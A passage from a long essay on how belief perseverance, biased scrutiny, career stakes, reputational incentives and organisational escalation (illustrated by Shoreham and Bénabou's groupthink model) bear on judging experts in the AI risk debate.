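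But both should still revise their views about the habits, with Ana's credence falling from 80% to 41% and Ben's from 20% to 4%. Ana is justified in thinking the report is probably worthless, but not in staying at 80%. So an expert's low opinion of the other side's research is weak evidence of bias, and whether that research changed her view at all is more informative. Anderson and colleagues similarly grant that when a theory has good support from several sources, it might be more irrational *not* to be suspicious of a challenge to it.

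The philosopher Thomas Kelly went further in 2008 and defended the extra scrutiny itself. Someone who looks hard at a study that contradicts her view often finds another explanation for its result. Once she knows of that explanation, she would be wrong to ignore it. Scientists also have good reason to spend their time on results that don't fit their theories, since they are most likely to learn something from those.

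His argument defends the person's conclusion about each study she examines, but her overall tally can still be wrong. Suppose there are five studies on each side, and two on each side have a serious flaw that would take a day to find. A researcher examines the five that oppose her view and correctly discards two, which leaves five in her favour and three against. But she knows that she hasn't examined the studies that support her view, and she has no reason to think they are better made. She should expect about two of those to be flawed as well, which would make the score three to three. If she reports it as five to three, she is overconfident, even though she judged each study she examined correctly.

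A veteran of the AI debate has spent many years making such choices about what to examine, and the imbalance can add up. An outsider can look for it by asking whether she has ever found a serious fault in research that supported her own side.

In 2014 the cognitive scientists Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed that two people can rationally move their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. For this to happen, they must disagree about how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, which they may do because they disagree about something else, such as the honesty of its source. Suppose an AI company announces that its new model has passed every safety test, and two readers each start with a 50% credence that the model is dangerous. One trusts the company, and expects such an announcement 90% of the time if the model is safe and 30% if it is dangerous.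 Her credence falls to 25%. The other thinks companies issue loud reassurances mainly when they are worried, and expects one 20% of the time if the model is safe and 60% if it is dangerous. His credence rises to 75%.

Polarisation alone therefore doesn't show that people are reasoning badly, although they may be. To judge their reasoning, we need to ask where their opinion of the company came from. If the second reader distrusts the company because of its past announcements, he has evidence for his distrust, but if he distrusts it because it keeps announcing that its models are safe, he is using his conclusion to support itself.

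### Numeracy and political identity

One might hope that people who are good with evidence are less prone to all this. An experiment by Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and two colleagues, first circulated in 2013, seemed to show the reverse. They gave about 1,100 American adults a table of results like this one, supposedly from a trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
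| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The cream seems to have done harm, since 75% of the people who used it improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't use it. At a glance it seems to work, because the largest number is 223. Most participants got the answer wrong, though people who had scored well on a numeracy test got it right more often.

Other participants saw the same numbers with different labels. The rows were cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns, and the columns showed whether crime had gone down or up. Swapping the column labels reversed the correct answer. These participants did better when the correct answer suited their politics, and the difference was larger among the more numerate. Kahan and his colleagues concluded that people use their skill to protect their standing in their political group. They suggested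 that numerate people work past the obvious answer to the right one only when they dislike the obvious one.

If this were true of experts, it would be a problem for anyone hoping to rely on them. Nearly everyone who argues about AI risk is highly numerate, and the theory would predict that the cleverest people on each side are the most biased.

The finding that numerate people reason in a more politically biased way has not held up well. Emil Persson and colleagues did not find the effect in a 2021 preregistered replication, for which they fixed their predictions and analysis in advance. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no sign of it in a large, representative sample of Americans. The simpler finding, that people read a table better when its answer suits them, has some support. Therese Lind and colleagues found this among Swedes looking at figures on the effects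 of taking in refugees, but they did not find more bias among numerate people.

Even the simpler finding may have little to do with identity. Tappin, Rand and Gordon Pennycook pointed out that Democrats and Republicans also start with different beliefs about whether gun control works. A person who believes that a ban reduces crime will be surprised by a table that seems to show the opposite, and may check it more carefully for that reason, even if she has no group to please. To show that identity is responsible, an experiment would have to change what people stand to lose socially without changing their prior beliefs, and comparing the two parties doesn't do that.

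People depend on their colleagues' good opinion, and the experiments don't rule out that this affects what they believe. But the experiments don't support treating a person's intelligence, or her membership in a camp, as evidence that she has misread the data.

### Arguing against one's own view

Many people explain stubbornness by cognitive dissonance, the theory that people find it unpleasant to hold inconsistent thoughts and change one of them to relieve the discomfort. The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed it in 1957. On this account, someone who has given up a better career for a cause can't comfortably think the cause is mistaken, and so comes to believe in it more.

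The most common test of the theory is the induced-compliance experiment. Students write an essay against their own opinion, for example in favour of higher tuition fees. The experimenter tells some of them that taking part is optional and simply instructs the others to write. The theory predicts that those who felt free to refuse will change their opinion more, because they can't blame anyone else for what they wrote.

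Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran this test with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. The 1983 study they modelled it on had 30 participants, ten in each condition, and reported an effect more than five times as large as is typical in social psychology. In the new study, people's opinions did not differ significantly according to how much choice they had about writing the essay. But people who wrote against their own view did shift towards what they had written, compared with people who wrote on a neutral topic.

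Critics of the replication replied that it hadn't made anyone feel unfree. On average, participants in the low-choice group rated their freedom to choose at the middle of the scale, so they may have experienced dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, accept that this could have contributed to the result. They also found nine earlier studies that reported support for the theory even though their low-choice groups had felt even freer. Another group of critics reanalysed the data and found that the freer people felt while writing against their view, the more they changed it. Sleegers and colleagues point out that people with strong opinions may both feel less free when writing such an essay and be less likely to change their minds, which would produce the same pattern without dissonance.

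They don't claim to have refuted the theory, since they tested only one type of experiment. But the older evidence from that type of experiment looks poor. They list about a hundred earlier studies, most with 8 to 25 people per condition and none preregistered. Small samples produce erratic estimates, and if journals mainly publish the striking ones, the published effects will be too large.

People who produce arguments for a position move towards it, whether or not they chose to produce them. This effect resembles what happened to the students who explained the firefighters, and it is arguably more relevant to AI risk than the effect that didn't appear. Trying to please the experimenter could also account for some of the shift, and so could dissonance in both groups. If producing arguments is responsible, a company spokesman who has to write that its products are safe may come to believe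 it, and so may a campaigner whose job is to write that they aren't, even if neither has sacrificed anything.

### The group that waited for the flood

The most famous story about people who can't give up a belief is in *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers by flying saucer. Neither the saucers nor the flood came. According to the book, her committed followers then believed more firmly and set out to win converts, though they had previously avoided publicity. People still tell the story whenever a predicted disaster doesn't happen on the date given, so it is an obvious one to tell about the alarmed camp.

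Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that most of this account is wrong. (He is an independent scholar, not the philosopher who defended uneven scrutiny.) He shows that the group was recruiting well before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's chief followers, had published her prophecy in a UFO magazine and announced a book of her teachings. According to the researchers' notes, he and another member worked hard to convert five visiting teenagers.

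The researchers also interfered. *Alarm Bells Went Off*, a news article in The Debrief on the dispute, reports that they and their paid observers made up a third of the membership. Martin treated Riecken as a figure of great spiritual importance. On the night the saucers failed to come, Riecken dismissed her first explanation, went outside, and asked Laughead to help him with his doubts. Laughead told him that he had given up everything and could not let himself doubt, which Riecken took as confirmation of Festinger's theory. Riecken then came back and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin did not produce the message that the group's goodness had persuaded God to call off the flood until after he had said this.

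Kelly says the belief soon collapsed. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the aliens to pick her up physically. She went on to teach for decades under another name, and her later followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, which contain no defense of the prophecy. Festinger also gave conflicting accounts of the group's commitment. In the 1956 book, only eight of the 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing were heavily committed, but a year later he wrote that the group of 25 to 30 believed completely.

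There are several objections to this reading. Kelly concedes that the group kept its belief for some days and that he found no record of Laughead or his wife formally recanting. Much of his case that they gave it up rests on their not mentioning it in later writings, but people also stay silent about things that embarrass them. Martin's remark to the magazine could as easily be a retreat to a vaguer claim as an admission of error, and Laughead told the same magazine that perhaps it was their spirits that had been lifted. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting and should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFO belief deepened after the failure. Kelly also says the researchers knew their book's main claims were false. Their notes are good evidence that they interfered, but weaker evidence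 that they knew this.

Kelly answers Gulyas by pointing to the Millerites, who expected Christ to return in 1844. Festinger and his co-authors counted them as people whose belief had failed, without suggesting that they should have given up Christianity. By that standard, Martin's continued belief in aliens doesn't count as holding on to her prophecy.

Whether Martin persisted in her belief therefore depends on how broadly one states it, and the same is true of the AI camps. When a forecaster moves the arrival of dangerous AI from 2025 to 2035, the thesis may never have depended on the date, or it may be so loose that no date could count against it. Martin's case can't show which explanation is right, and the comparison with her isn't evidence about whether the thesis is sensible.

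One small group also cannot show what usually happens. Dawson (1999) reviewed studies of failed prophecies and found five patterns, from groups that survived and started recruiting to groups that fell apart. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, disputes the common view that such groups generally survive. He found that of five cases in an influential earlier review, two groups had broken up at once and a third had lost many of its members. Groups that survive are easier to find and study than those that vanish, so a collection of known cases will exaggerate survival. The same caution applies to AI risk, because people who lost confidence and moved to another field no longer appear on panels. Looking only at the remaining veterans therefore understates how often people change their minds.

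### From short experiments to long careers

Two of these findings are solid enough to use when judging an expert. People who have explained why something is true tend to keep partly believing it after their original evidence is discredited. They also examine unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence, which is often reasonable for a single piece of evidence and misleads mainly when the effect adds up over many. The evidence is too weak to support the popular claims that clever people are especially good at fooling themselves, that making sacrifices for a belief strengthens it, and that believers become more fervent when their predictions fail.

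The students in the firefighter study had no stake in the answer, and Anderson and colleagues chose the topic partly because nobody had strong feelings about it or any commitment to it. So people can hold on to discredited beliefs without a salary or reputation to protect, and an expert who does so isn't necessarily doing it because of her career. This also complicates comparing her with a disinterested person, since a newcomer who has spent a month writing up the case for one camp may have no stake and still be overconfident. The best person for comparison has read the evidence but hasn't yet argued for either side.

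The effect could be stronger or weaker after twenty years. A veteran has explained her view hundreds of times, in public, to people who agreed with her. But she has probably also answered opponents who offered the opposite explanation, which the students never had to do. Anderson and colleagues suggest that considering opposing explanations might reduce the effect. The experimenters also measured opinions within a single session, so their results don't show whether the leftover belief would have lasted a week.

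The percentages certainly don't carry over to experts. The students had only two cases to go on, and both were discredited, whereas an expert's view usually rests on many findings. Suppose she is at 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1, and one of her findings, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, turns out to be worthless. Her odds should fall to about 3.3 to 1 and her credence to 77%, so she is right to change her view only slightly. An outsider can detect perseverance only when the lost evidence was a large part of the case. An expert who has just lost a finding has a motive to remember it as a small part, so what she said about its importance before it failed is a better guide.

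## What a change of mind would cost a person

The students who invented theories about firefighters had nothing to lose by giving them up. People who have worked on AI risk for years usually have something to lose by changing their minds. What they would lose varies greatly among them, and an outsider can work out much of it from public information.

A simple form can list what a person would lose by announcing tomorrow that they had changed their mind, under five headings: income and equity, skills with no other market, published books and slogans, friends, and sense of purpose. The table shows the completed form for four invented but typical people. Nora and Daniel belong to the alarmed camp, and Grace and Victor to the dismissive camp.

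| | Nora, safety researcher on grants | Daniel, campaigner with a book | Grace, laboratory engineer with shares | Victor, commentator known for scepticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and equity | A two-year grant from a funder worried about catastrophe | Donors' money, royalties, speaking fees | A high salary, and shares worth far more | Newsletter subscriptions, speaking fees |
| Skills with no other market | Few, since any technology company would hire her | Contacts and standing within one movement | Almost none | A detailed knowledge of what AI gets wrong |
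| Books and slogans | Technical papers that rarely mention the size of the risk | A book whose title says AI will kill everyone | Nothing in public | "It's only autocomplete", repeated for eight years |
| Friends | Her partner and most of her friends work in the field | Volunteers he recruited himself | Colleagues who think the product is safe | Fellow sceptics who would feel let down |
| Sense of purpose | Helping to prevent a disaster | Having warned people in time | Building something useful | Stopping people from being fooled |

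Grace has the most money at stake, but it may have little influence on what she believes. If she privately decides that the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, she still owns her shares. She would lose some of them only if she resigned early, or spoke out and got sacked. But a change of belief could damage her sense of purpose even if she told no one. So it helps to note beside each entry whether the person would lose it by changing their mind, by saying so, or by acting on it.

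The form should also include what the person would gain from changing their mind. Nora could earn much more at a technology company, which gives her a financial reason to leave the field. Victor would lose some subscribers if he announced that he had been wrong, but people are interested when a famous sceptic converts, so he might gain more subscribers than he lost.

It also matters how far someone can move before losing anything. Suppose Nora puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20%. She could come down to 5% and her funder would probably go on paying for her work. Daniel is at 95%. If he came down to 60%, he would still be clearly alarmed, but he would have to disown the title of his book. He therefore has much less room to move than she does. If Nora's estimate has not moved in ten years, even within the range her funder would probably accept, her grant is a poor explanation.

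### Being stuck in a career

Organisational psychologists study some of these costs as career entrenchment. In 1995 Kerry Carson, Paula Phillips Carson and Arthur Bedeian published a questionnaire that measures it in three parts: what people have invested in a career, such as training that would be worth little elsewhere; the emotional cost of leaving; and how few good alternatives they think they have. Researchers who later followed medical technologists for five years found that the first two parts may be a single factor, which they called accumulated costs, with limited alternatives as the other.

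Someone who has accumulated a lot to lose by leaving can still have good alternatives. Nora would see much less of her friends if she left, but she has excellent alternatives. A 55-year-old policy analyst who has only ever worked on AI catastrophe may have neither the time nor the credentials to start again.

Career entrenchment means being stuck in an occupation, not in a belief. People who can't leave a career may talk themselves out of their misgivings about it. Some writers on ageing librarians have suggested this as one reason those late in their careers report such high satisfaction, but the dissatisfied librarians may have left years earlier.

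### Why experts might overreact early and under-react late

Even someone with no money or friends at stake may want to hide a change of mind, because other people judge her ability by how she revises her views. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who repeatedly decides how much to invest in a project. He knows how good he is at learning, and he privately receives evidence about the project over time. A more able manager's evidence is more accurate. Onlookers can see neither his ability nor his evidence, so they judge his ability by how much he changes his investment.

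The same thing could happen to people who forecast AI. Suppose several forecasters estimate what percentage of office work AI will do in 2035. They all start from the same published figure, which is typically off by 20 points. Each year every forecaster privately gets a new piece of evidence, which is typically off by 10 points for a quick learner and by 40 for a slow one. If they all follow Bayes' rule, their estimates will typically change by these amounts (the figures are standard deviations, and assume that the errors follow a bell curve):

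| Typical change in the estimate | Quick learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 17.9 points | 8.9 points |
| Year 2 | 6.0 points | 7.3 points |
| Year 3 | 3.7 points | 6.2 points |

A quick learner gets close to the answer in the first year and has little left to correct, while a slow learner is still making corrections in the third. Onlookers are therefore right to treat a large early change as a sign of ability and a large late change as a sign that the earlier estimates were poor.

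This gives forecasters a reason to misreport. Suppose onlookers think a certain forecaster is equally likely to be a quick or a slow learner, and believe the figures she announces. In year 1 her evidence justifies a change of 8 points. If she announces 8, they will put the chance that she is a quick learner at 40%, but if she announces 20, they will put it at 77%. In year 3 her evidence again justifies a change of 8 points. Judging by that year's change alone, onlookers will put the chance at 27% if she announces 8 and at 60% if she announces only 2. She therefore looks best if she exaggerates her changes when she is new and understates them once she has a record. Onlookers may learn to allow for this, but then a forecaster who reports honestly looks worse than she is, so she still has a reason to misreport.

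The manager in Prendergast and Stole's model misleads other people but not himself. If the model fits the AI debate, some veterans have changed their minds by more than they admit. Their public statements would look just like entrenchment, even though they had privately updated their credence to match the evidence. An anonymous survey might reveal the difference between their public and private views.

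The model also gives a reason for caution when comparing a veteran with newcomers. Newcomers have no past statements to defend, but they have a reputation to build, and a startling claim is one way to build it. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025), a theoretical paper, similarly suggests that little-known experts may take risks to build a record and become cautious once established.

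According to *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of such models, the late reluctance to revise arises if each new observation adds sufficiently less information than the one before. That may not have been true of AI after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. When unusually informative evidence arrives in year 3, quick learners also have to make large changes, so a large change no longer suggests that someone is a slow learner. A veteran who revised in 2023 could point to the new systems and lose little face, but one who has gradually come to doubt an argument from 2014 has no such excuse.

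*Mind Changes and the Design of Reporting Protocols* (Li 2005) shows that a change of mind can even be a sign of ability, using a different model in which the able expert's evidence may improve faster than the mediocre expert's. Experts are rewarded most for being right both times, so a mediocre expert is tempted to repeat his first answer even when later evidence contradicts it. Suppose later evidence contradicts the first answer of 40 in every 100 able experts and 50 in every 100 mediocre ones, but 30 of those 50 repeat their answer anyway. Then 40 able experts publicly change their answer and only 20 mediocre ones do. The result depends on everyone eventually finding out who was right, which may take decades in the case of AI risk. Li also finds that an expert who reports only once, at the end, has no earlier answer to defend, but few people who comment on AI for a living can wait and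 report only once.

These results describe idealised experts, and there is little direct evidence that real experts behave this way. Greenwood and Nagel (2008), in *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles*, found that around the peak of the technology bubble, younger fund managers had invested more heavily in technology stocks than older ones, and that only the younger ones chased trends. This pattern fits early overreaction, but inexperience, which they were studying, explains it at least as well as a wish to look clever does.

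### Whether persistence pays

Onlookers tend to trust people who stick with a losing course. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) told 429 American adults a story like Arkes and Blumer's about the plane, in which a chief executive either finished an inferior product or cut his losses. Those who read that he finished it rated his integrity and benevolence higher, by about 0.4 standard deviations. They also thought he was funnier, so they may have rated him higher partly because they liked him more in general. They rated his ability only slightly higher, and that difference was not statistically significant.

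In a second experiment, 602 people each received a small sum and could send any part of it to a stranger. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the stranger decided how much to give back. People sent 29% more when they believed the stranger had chosen to finish the inferior product. A third experiment found that this trust was slightly justified. Those who had chosen to finish the product returned 35% of the money on average, compared with 31% for those who had not. Participants were no more likely to persist when they knew the other player would see their choice, which suggests they weren't trying to impress anyone. Dorison and colleagues think people may be so used to guarding their reputation that they do it even in private.

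The sums were small, and the players never met again. The reward was also mostly for good character, whereas the manager in Prendergast and Stole's model wants to look competent. The evidence on competence is mixed, since Umphres (2020), a dissertation that includes an earlier version of this work, found that people rated those who persisted after an investment as more competent.

The chief executive who stopped had abandoned a project, and people may judge a change of opinion differently. Daniel would let down volunteers who had relied on him if he shut down his campaign. If he kept it going but said the risk was 60%, the volunteers would have less reason to complain, though his opponents would certainly quote him.

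### Scientists who admit a mistake

Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, tested whether scientists overestimate how much admitting they were wrong would damage their reputation. They asked 281 published scientists, mostly psychologists, to imagine that another laboratory had twice failed to replicate a finding. About half imagined a finding of their own that they were proud of, and the rest imagined someone else's. In the scenario, the original author then posted online either that he or she seemed to have been wrong or that the effect was probably still real. The scientists rated the damage to the author's reputation on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 was the most damage.

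| Average damage to reputation | Author admits error | Author does not |
|---|---|---|
| Own finding: what other scientists would think | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| Someone else's finding: what I would think | 2.09 | 2.38 |

The scientists expected others to judge them more harshly than they said they would judge a colleague. They also thought better of a colleague who admitted an error, but did not expect the same credit for admitting their own.

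The first finding is less secure than it looks, because one group rated what "other scientists" would think and the other rated what they themselves would think. If people imagine that they are kinder than their colleagues, the gap would appear even if everyone's fears were accurate. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* also cites research with American survey respondents as a sign that the fears may be well founded. The comparison between admitting and refusing avoids this problem because both cases used the same wording. But many participants came through Twitter, where scientists who favour replication may have been especially active, and all of them were judging an imaginary case.

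For the Loss-of-Confidence Project, described in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) invited psychologists to state publicly that they no longer trusted one of their own findings because of a mistake for which they took responsibility. They received 13 statements. Christopher Chabris, for example, had reported in 1992 that chess masters recognise positions faster with the right half of the brain. He wrote that he and his co-author had analysed the data in many ways and published the most favourable result. He added that the claim might still be true, but that their experiment was no reason to believe it. The students in the firefighter study should have drawn the same distinction.

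In an anonymous survey by the same project, 44% of 316 scientists said they had lost confidence in at least one of their findings. Only 17% of these cases were on the public record. Among those who had kept quiet, 68% said they weren't sure enough, 46% thought the finding had attracted too little attention to matter, and 33% worried about their co-authors' feelings. Only 24% mentioned how others would see their loss of confidence. People may not like to admit to that fear, even anonymously, but it does not seem to be the main obstacle. The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for scientists in general. But if they apply even roughly to AI, someone's silence is weak evidence that her view hasn't changed.

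Rohrer and colleagues say the public response to their project was overwhelmingly positive. But psychology was going through a period of self-criticism at the time, and a scientist who gives up one paper keeps all the others. Their experience is encouraging for Nora, who could withdraw an argument and still have a body of work. It is much less relevant to Daniel or Victor, whose reputations rest on a single claim.

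### Ng and Bengio on motives

In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in his newsletter The Batch, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng lists several rewards for raising alarm about AI. Alarm attracts attention and investors, he writes. It can also persuade governments to burden a company's competitors, and it can create business for firms that help others comply with new rules. He says he has seen people start with mild warnings, receive some praise, and become more alarmist. He thinks some then keep going because they feel obliged to be consistent with what they have said.

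Ng bases this only on his own observations and names nobody who went through it. Most of the rewards he describes go to company founders and would do little for Nora. The same process could just as easily happen to Victor, whose readers presumably liked "It's only autocomplete" more than his earlier, more careful articles. But Ng adds that any particular person's motives are "hard to guess", so he prefers to argue about the merits of policies. He also declares his own interest as a strong supporter of the AI community and open-source software.

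In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio describes why changing one's mind about AI risk can be hard for people who build AI. He writes that it is painful to think one may have contributed to something very destructive, and that people naturally brush the thought aside or look for reassuring arguments. Bengio began his research career in 1986 and helped develop the methods behind today's systems. In May 2023 the BBC ran a headline saying he felt "lost" over his life's work. He denies saying this. He told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers and identities around doing something useful.

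He thinks he did this himself. He read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the dangers of advanced AI and understood its arguments, but went on feeling good about his own work. When ChatGPT came out, his first reaction was to look for its failures. Within a month or two he was impressed. He later cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He then signed an open letter calling for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4.

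Bengio gives two possible explanations for why the book didn't change his mind in 2019. One is that he had a stake, and the other is that he believed human-level AI was a long way off, which would have made the danger seem remote even to someone with no stake. He doesn't say how much each contributed. If he can't separate them in his own case, an outsider is unlikely to do better.

Bengio had as much invested in AI as almost anyone, yet he changed his mind. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, has moved the other way, publicly criticising some of his own earlier arguments for the danger. So people can change their minds despite having a large stake in a view. But Bengio may have lost less than he feared, since he kept his scientific reputation and found a new purpose in warning about the risk. He would now have something to lose by changing back, so anyone judging his present confidence needs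 to reassess what he has at stake. He more or less accepts this, since he asks people with strong positions on both sides, including himself, to examine what lies behind their certainty, whereas Ng's letter covers only the motives for alarm.

### Using the list

A statement that goes against a person's own interests deserves extra weight. Suppose an engineer like Grace would warn the public 12% of the time if the danger were real and 2% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 6, so her warning should raise a listener's credence that the danger is real from 10% to 40%. That calculation works for an engineer chosen in advance. But AI companies employ thousands of engineers, and if 2% of them would give false alarms, journalists will find some to interview even if there is no danger. An outsider should ask how many others in the same position said nothing, though some of them may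 have had doubts they kept to themselves.

When people say what suits them, knowing what they have to lose can at least help an outsider decide which of their claims to check first. Daniel's most doubtful claims are likely to be the ones his title depends on. Grace's are likely to be about her own employer's models, and Victor's are likely to be his explanations of why the latest system doesn't really do what he once called impossible. Nora's account of why her own line of research is the one that matters also deserves a second opinion. Since all four have something to lose, adding up the stakes can't settle which camp is right.

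## Why organisations persist, and when they stop

Grace or Victor could change their mind one evening and tell nobody, but an organisation can't, because it acts through budgets, contracts and hiring. These can keep it on the same course long after many of its staff have begun to doubt. Barry Staw, who ran the business game with the two product lines, came to think that self-justification only partly explained escalation. He and Jerry Ross sorted its causes into four groups.

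Project causes are features of the project itself, such as what it would cost to close and how much of the spending the owner could recover. When a project earns nothing until it is finished, managers expect years of losses, so the losses give them little warning of failure. Psychological causes, such as the wish to justify past spending, are the ones the laboratory experiments looked for. Social causes involve other people. A manager may carry on so that rivals don't see him fail, and his subordinates may soften bad news before passing it up. Structural causes come from the organisation. Staff defend the project that employs them, rules are slow to change, and a product can become so closely tied to a company's name that nobody will consider dropping it. Staw's example was Pan Am, which sold its profitable hotels and property and kept its struggling airline.

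### The Shoreham nuclear plant

Ross and Staw thought these causes tend to take effect in roughly that order. In *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (1993), they tested the idea on the Shoreham nuclear power plant, which the Long Island Lighting Company built in New York State. When the company announced the plant in 1966, it expected to pay $75 million. Over the next 23 years the cost rose to more than $5 billion, and the plant never opened.

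The project looked good at first. Demand for electricity on Long Island was growing by more than 10% a year, the federal government was urging power companies to build nuclear plants, and the plant was due to start in 1973. In 1968 the company enlarged the design from 540 to 820 megawatts and planned two more reactors nearby. These changes delayed the project and raised its cost. Construction did not begin until the early 1970s.

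By the late 1970s the expected cost was close to $2 billion, partly because of low productivity on the site and partly because the regulator had ordered design changes. One would expect psychological causes to be strongest at this point, when the company had spent a great deal and had nothing to show for it. Social causes would have followed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, when 15,000 people demonstrated against Shoreham and managers had to defend it in public.

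In 1983 the county legislature voted 15 to 1 that nobody could evacuate the area safely in an emergency, and the state governor told his officials not to approve any evacuation plan. The plant could not open without one, but the company finished building it in 1984 anyway. By then it had put so much money into Shoreham that writing off the plant might have bankrupted the company, which is a structural cause of persistence. The company held out until 1989, when it agreed never to run the plant in a deal that passed most of the cost to its customers, with a 3% surcharge on electricity bills for 30 years.

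Ross and Staw thought the case supported their sequence, but it fit only loosely. They had to add a fifth group of causes for outside pressures, such as governments and local businesses. By 1997 Staw thought there was little evidence for a fixed order. Shoreham is also famous because it went so badly, and projects that overran and then paid off seldom become case studies in escalation. Some of the persistence may have been sensible. In 1984 the plant was complete, so opening it would have cost little compared with what it could earn, and a modest chance of a licence could have justified waiting. The decisions of the 1970s are harder to defend, because most of the money was still unspent.

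Organisations often stop when the people who made the original decision leave. Staw and two colleagues found in 1997 that banks tended to stop extending bad loans after the managers who had approved them left. Among more than 3,000 American firms, unplanned departures of chief executives came before new closures of operations, not after them. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, a study of a working organisation, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon found conditional support for giving later decisions to someone other than the original decision-maker. But clearer judgment may not be the only reason newcomers stop, since a new chief executive has every reason to declare losses early, while people still blame the last one.

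### How denial spreads among colleagues

The first person to notice a mistake may not correct everyone else, and *Groupthink*, by the economist Roland Bénabou, offers a mathematical model of why. The model assumes that people enjoy or dread the future in advance, and that they have some control over how they interpret and remember bad news. Denying bad news makes the wait more pleasant but leads to worse decisions. Whether denial is worthwhile for one person depends on how her colleagues' mistakes affect her.

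Suppose Ruth and Owen run a small company and learn that its product won't sell. Each can face the news and stop spending, or deny it and carry on. A partner who carries on will eventually lose 10 points. Until then, a partner in denial enjoys looking forward to a profit of 8 points and assumes the other sees things the same way. A partner who faces the news expects what will really happen. Each partner's total is the feeling beforehand plus the eventual result.

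The table gives Ruth's total. In the middle case the partners share their debts, so Owen's spending costs her 5 as well. In the last case his spending leaves her with equipment worth 5.

| | Owen faces the news | Owen denies it, which costs Ruth 5 | Owen denies it, which earns Ruth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth faces the news | 0 | −5 − 5 = −10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Ruth denies it | 8 − 10 = −2 | 8 − 10 − 5 = −7 | 8 − 10 + 5 = 3 |

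If Owen faces the news, Ruth does better to face it too. If he denies it and they share their debts, she is better off denying it too, because facing it would mean dreading a loss and then suffering it. The same is true for Owen. The partners can therefore settle into both facing the news, at 0 points each, or both denying it, at −7 each. If both deny it, neither can gain by facing it alone. But if Owen's denial benefits Ruth, she gains 7 points from facing the news, compared with 2 if he faced it too.

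In an earlier version of *Groupthink*, Bénabou called this "Mutually Assured Delusion". He also concluded that in a hierarchy both realism and denial spread from the top down, because a junior employee usually has more to fear from the director's mistakes than the director has from the employee's.

The model shows that denial can spread among people who are each doing the best they can for themselves. It doesn't show how often this happens, and the result depends on the payoffs chosen. If the spender lost 14 points by carrying on instead of 10, Ruth would face the news whatever Owen did.

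An engineer at an AI company who suspects that its models could cause a catastrophe is in the middle case. Her colleagues will go on building the models, and she will suffer the outcome with everyone else, so being right does little for her except make her unhappy. At a safety institute, the unwelcome news would be that the danger is much smaller than the staff had thought. A researcher who realised this might benefit from her colleagues' continued alarm, because it would bring in the grants that fund her salary. On these assumptions, denial should spread more easily at the AI company. But the institute's staff could also be in the middle case, if an exposed false alarm would ruin the reputation of everyone who had worked there. They would also have a reason to welcome the news, since it would mean they were less likely to die.

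### Organisations built on a view of AI risk

In 2018 the AI researcher Andrew Critch included escalation of commitment in a draft list of biases that could affect judgements about AI risk. He worried that a team might build a very powerful system, find it hard to control, and keep working on the same design instead of switching to a safer one. A prospective co-author asked him to remove the material because AI researchers wouldn't know the psychology. Critch thought he had chosen findings that replicated well, but he now seems to have been too generous to escalation, because attempts to repeat Staw's game have had mixed results. Shoreham is a better reason to share his worry, because a team with a nearly finished model, a launch date and an enormous computing bill is in much the same position as the lighting company in the late 1970s.

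A safety institute usually has less to write off, because it owns little equipment and its researchers could find other work. The structural causes of persistence may be just as strong, though, because it hired its staff and attracted its donors on the understanding that the danger was real. Ross and Staw also noted that an organisation running several projects can continue a failing one indefinitely by offsetting its losses with profits elsewhere. A developer with a popular chatbot can do this, as can a foundation with fifty grants.

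Funders can also discourage organisations from stopping. In 2023 the Alignment of Complex Systems group, based in Prague, chose not to pursue several ideas it had for making language models more capable. One of its members later complained that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. Over the next two years the group struggled to keep staff and raise money, although this might have happened anyway.

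A company can take a risk that nearly all its employees would refuse. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay about AI developers, points out that a company is worth nothing after either bankruptcy or the end of the world. If it cared only about money, it would therefore prefer a 10% chance of destroying everything to the certain loss of 20% of its market. The essay suggests that a company might come to act on this preference by hiring people who sincerely think the risk is low, by replacing anyone who objects, so that objecting seems pointless, or by dividing the worrying facts among teams that rarely talk to each other.

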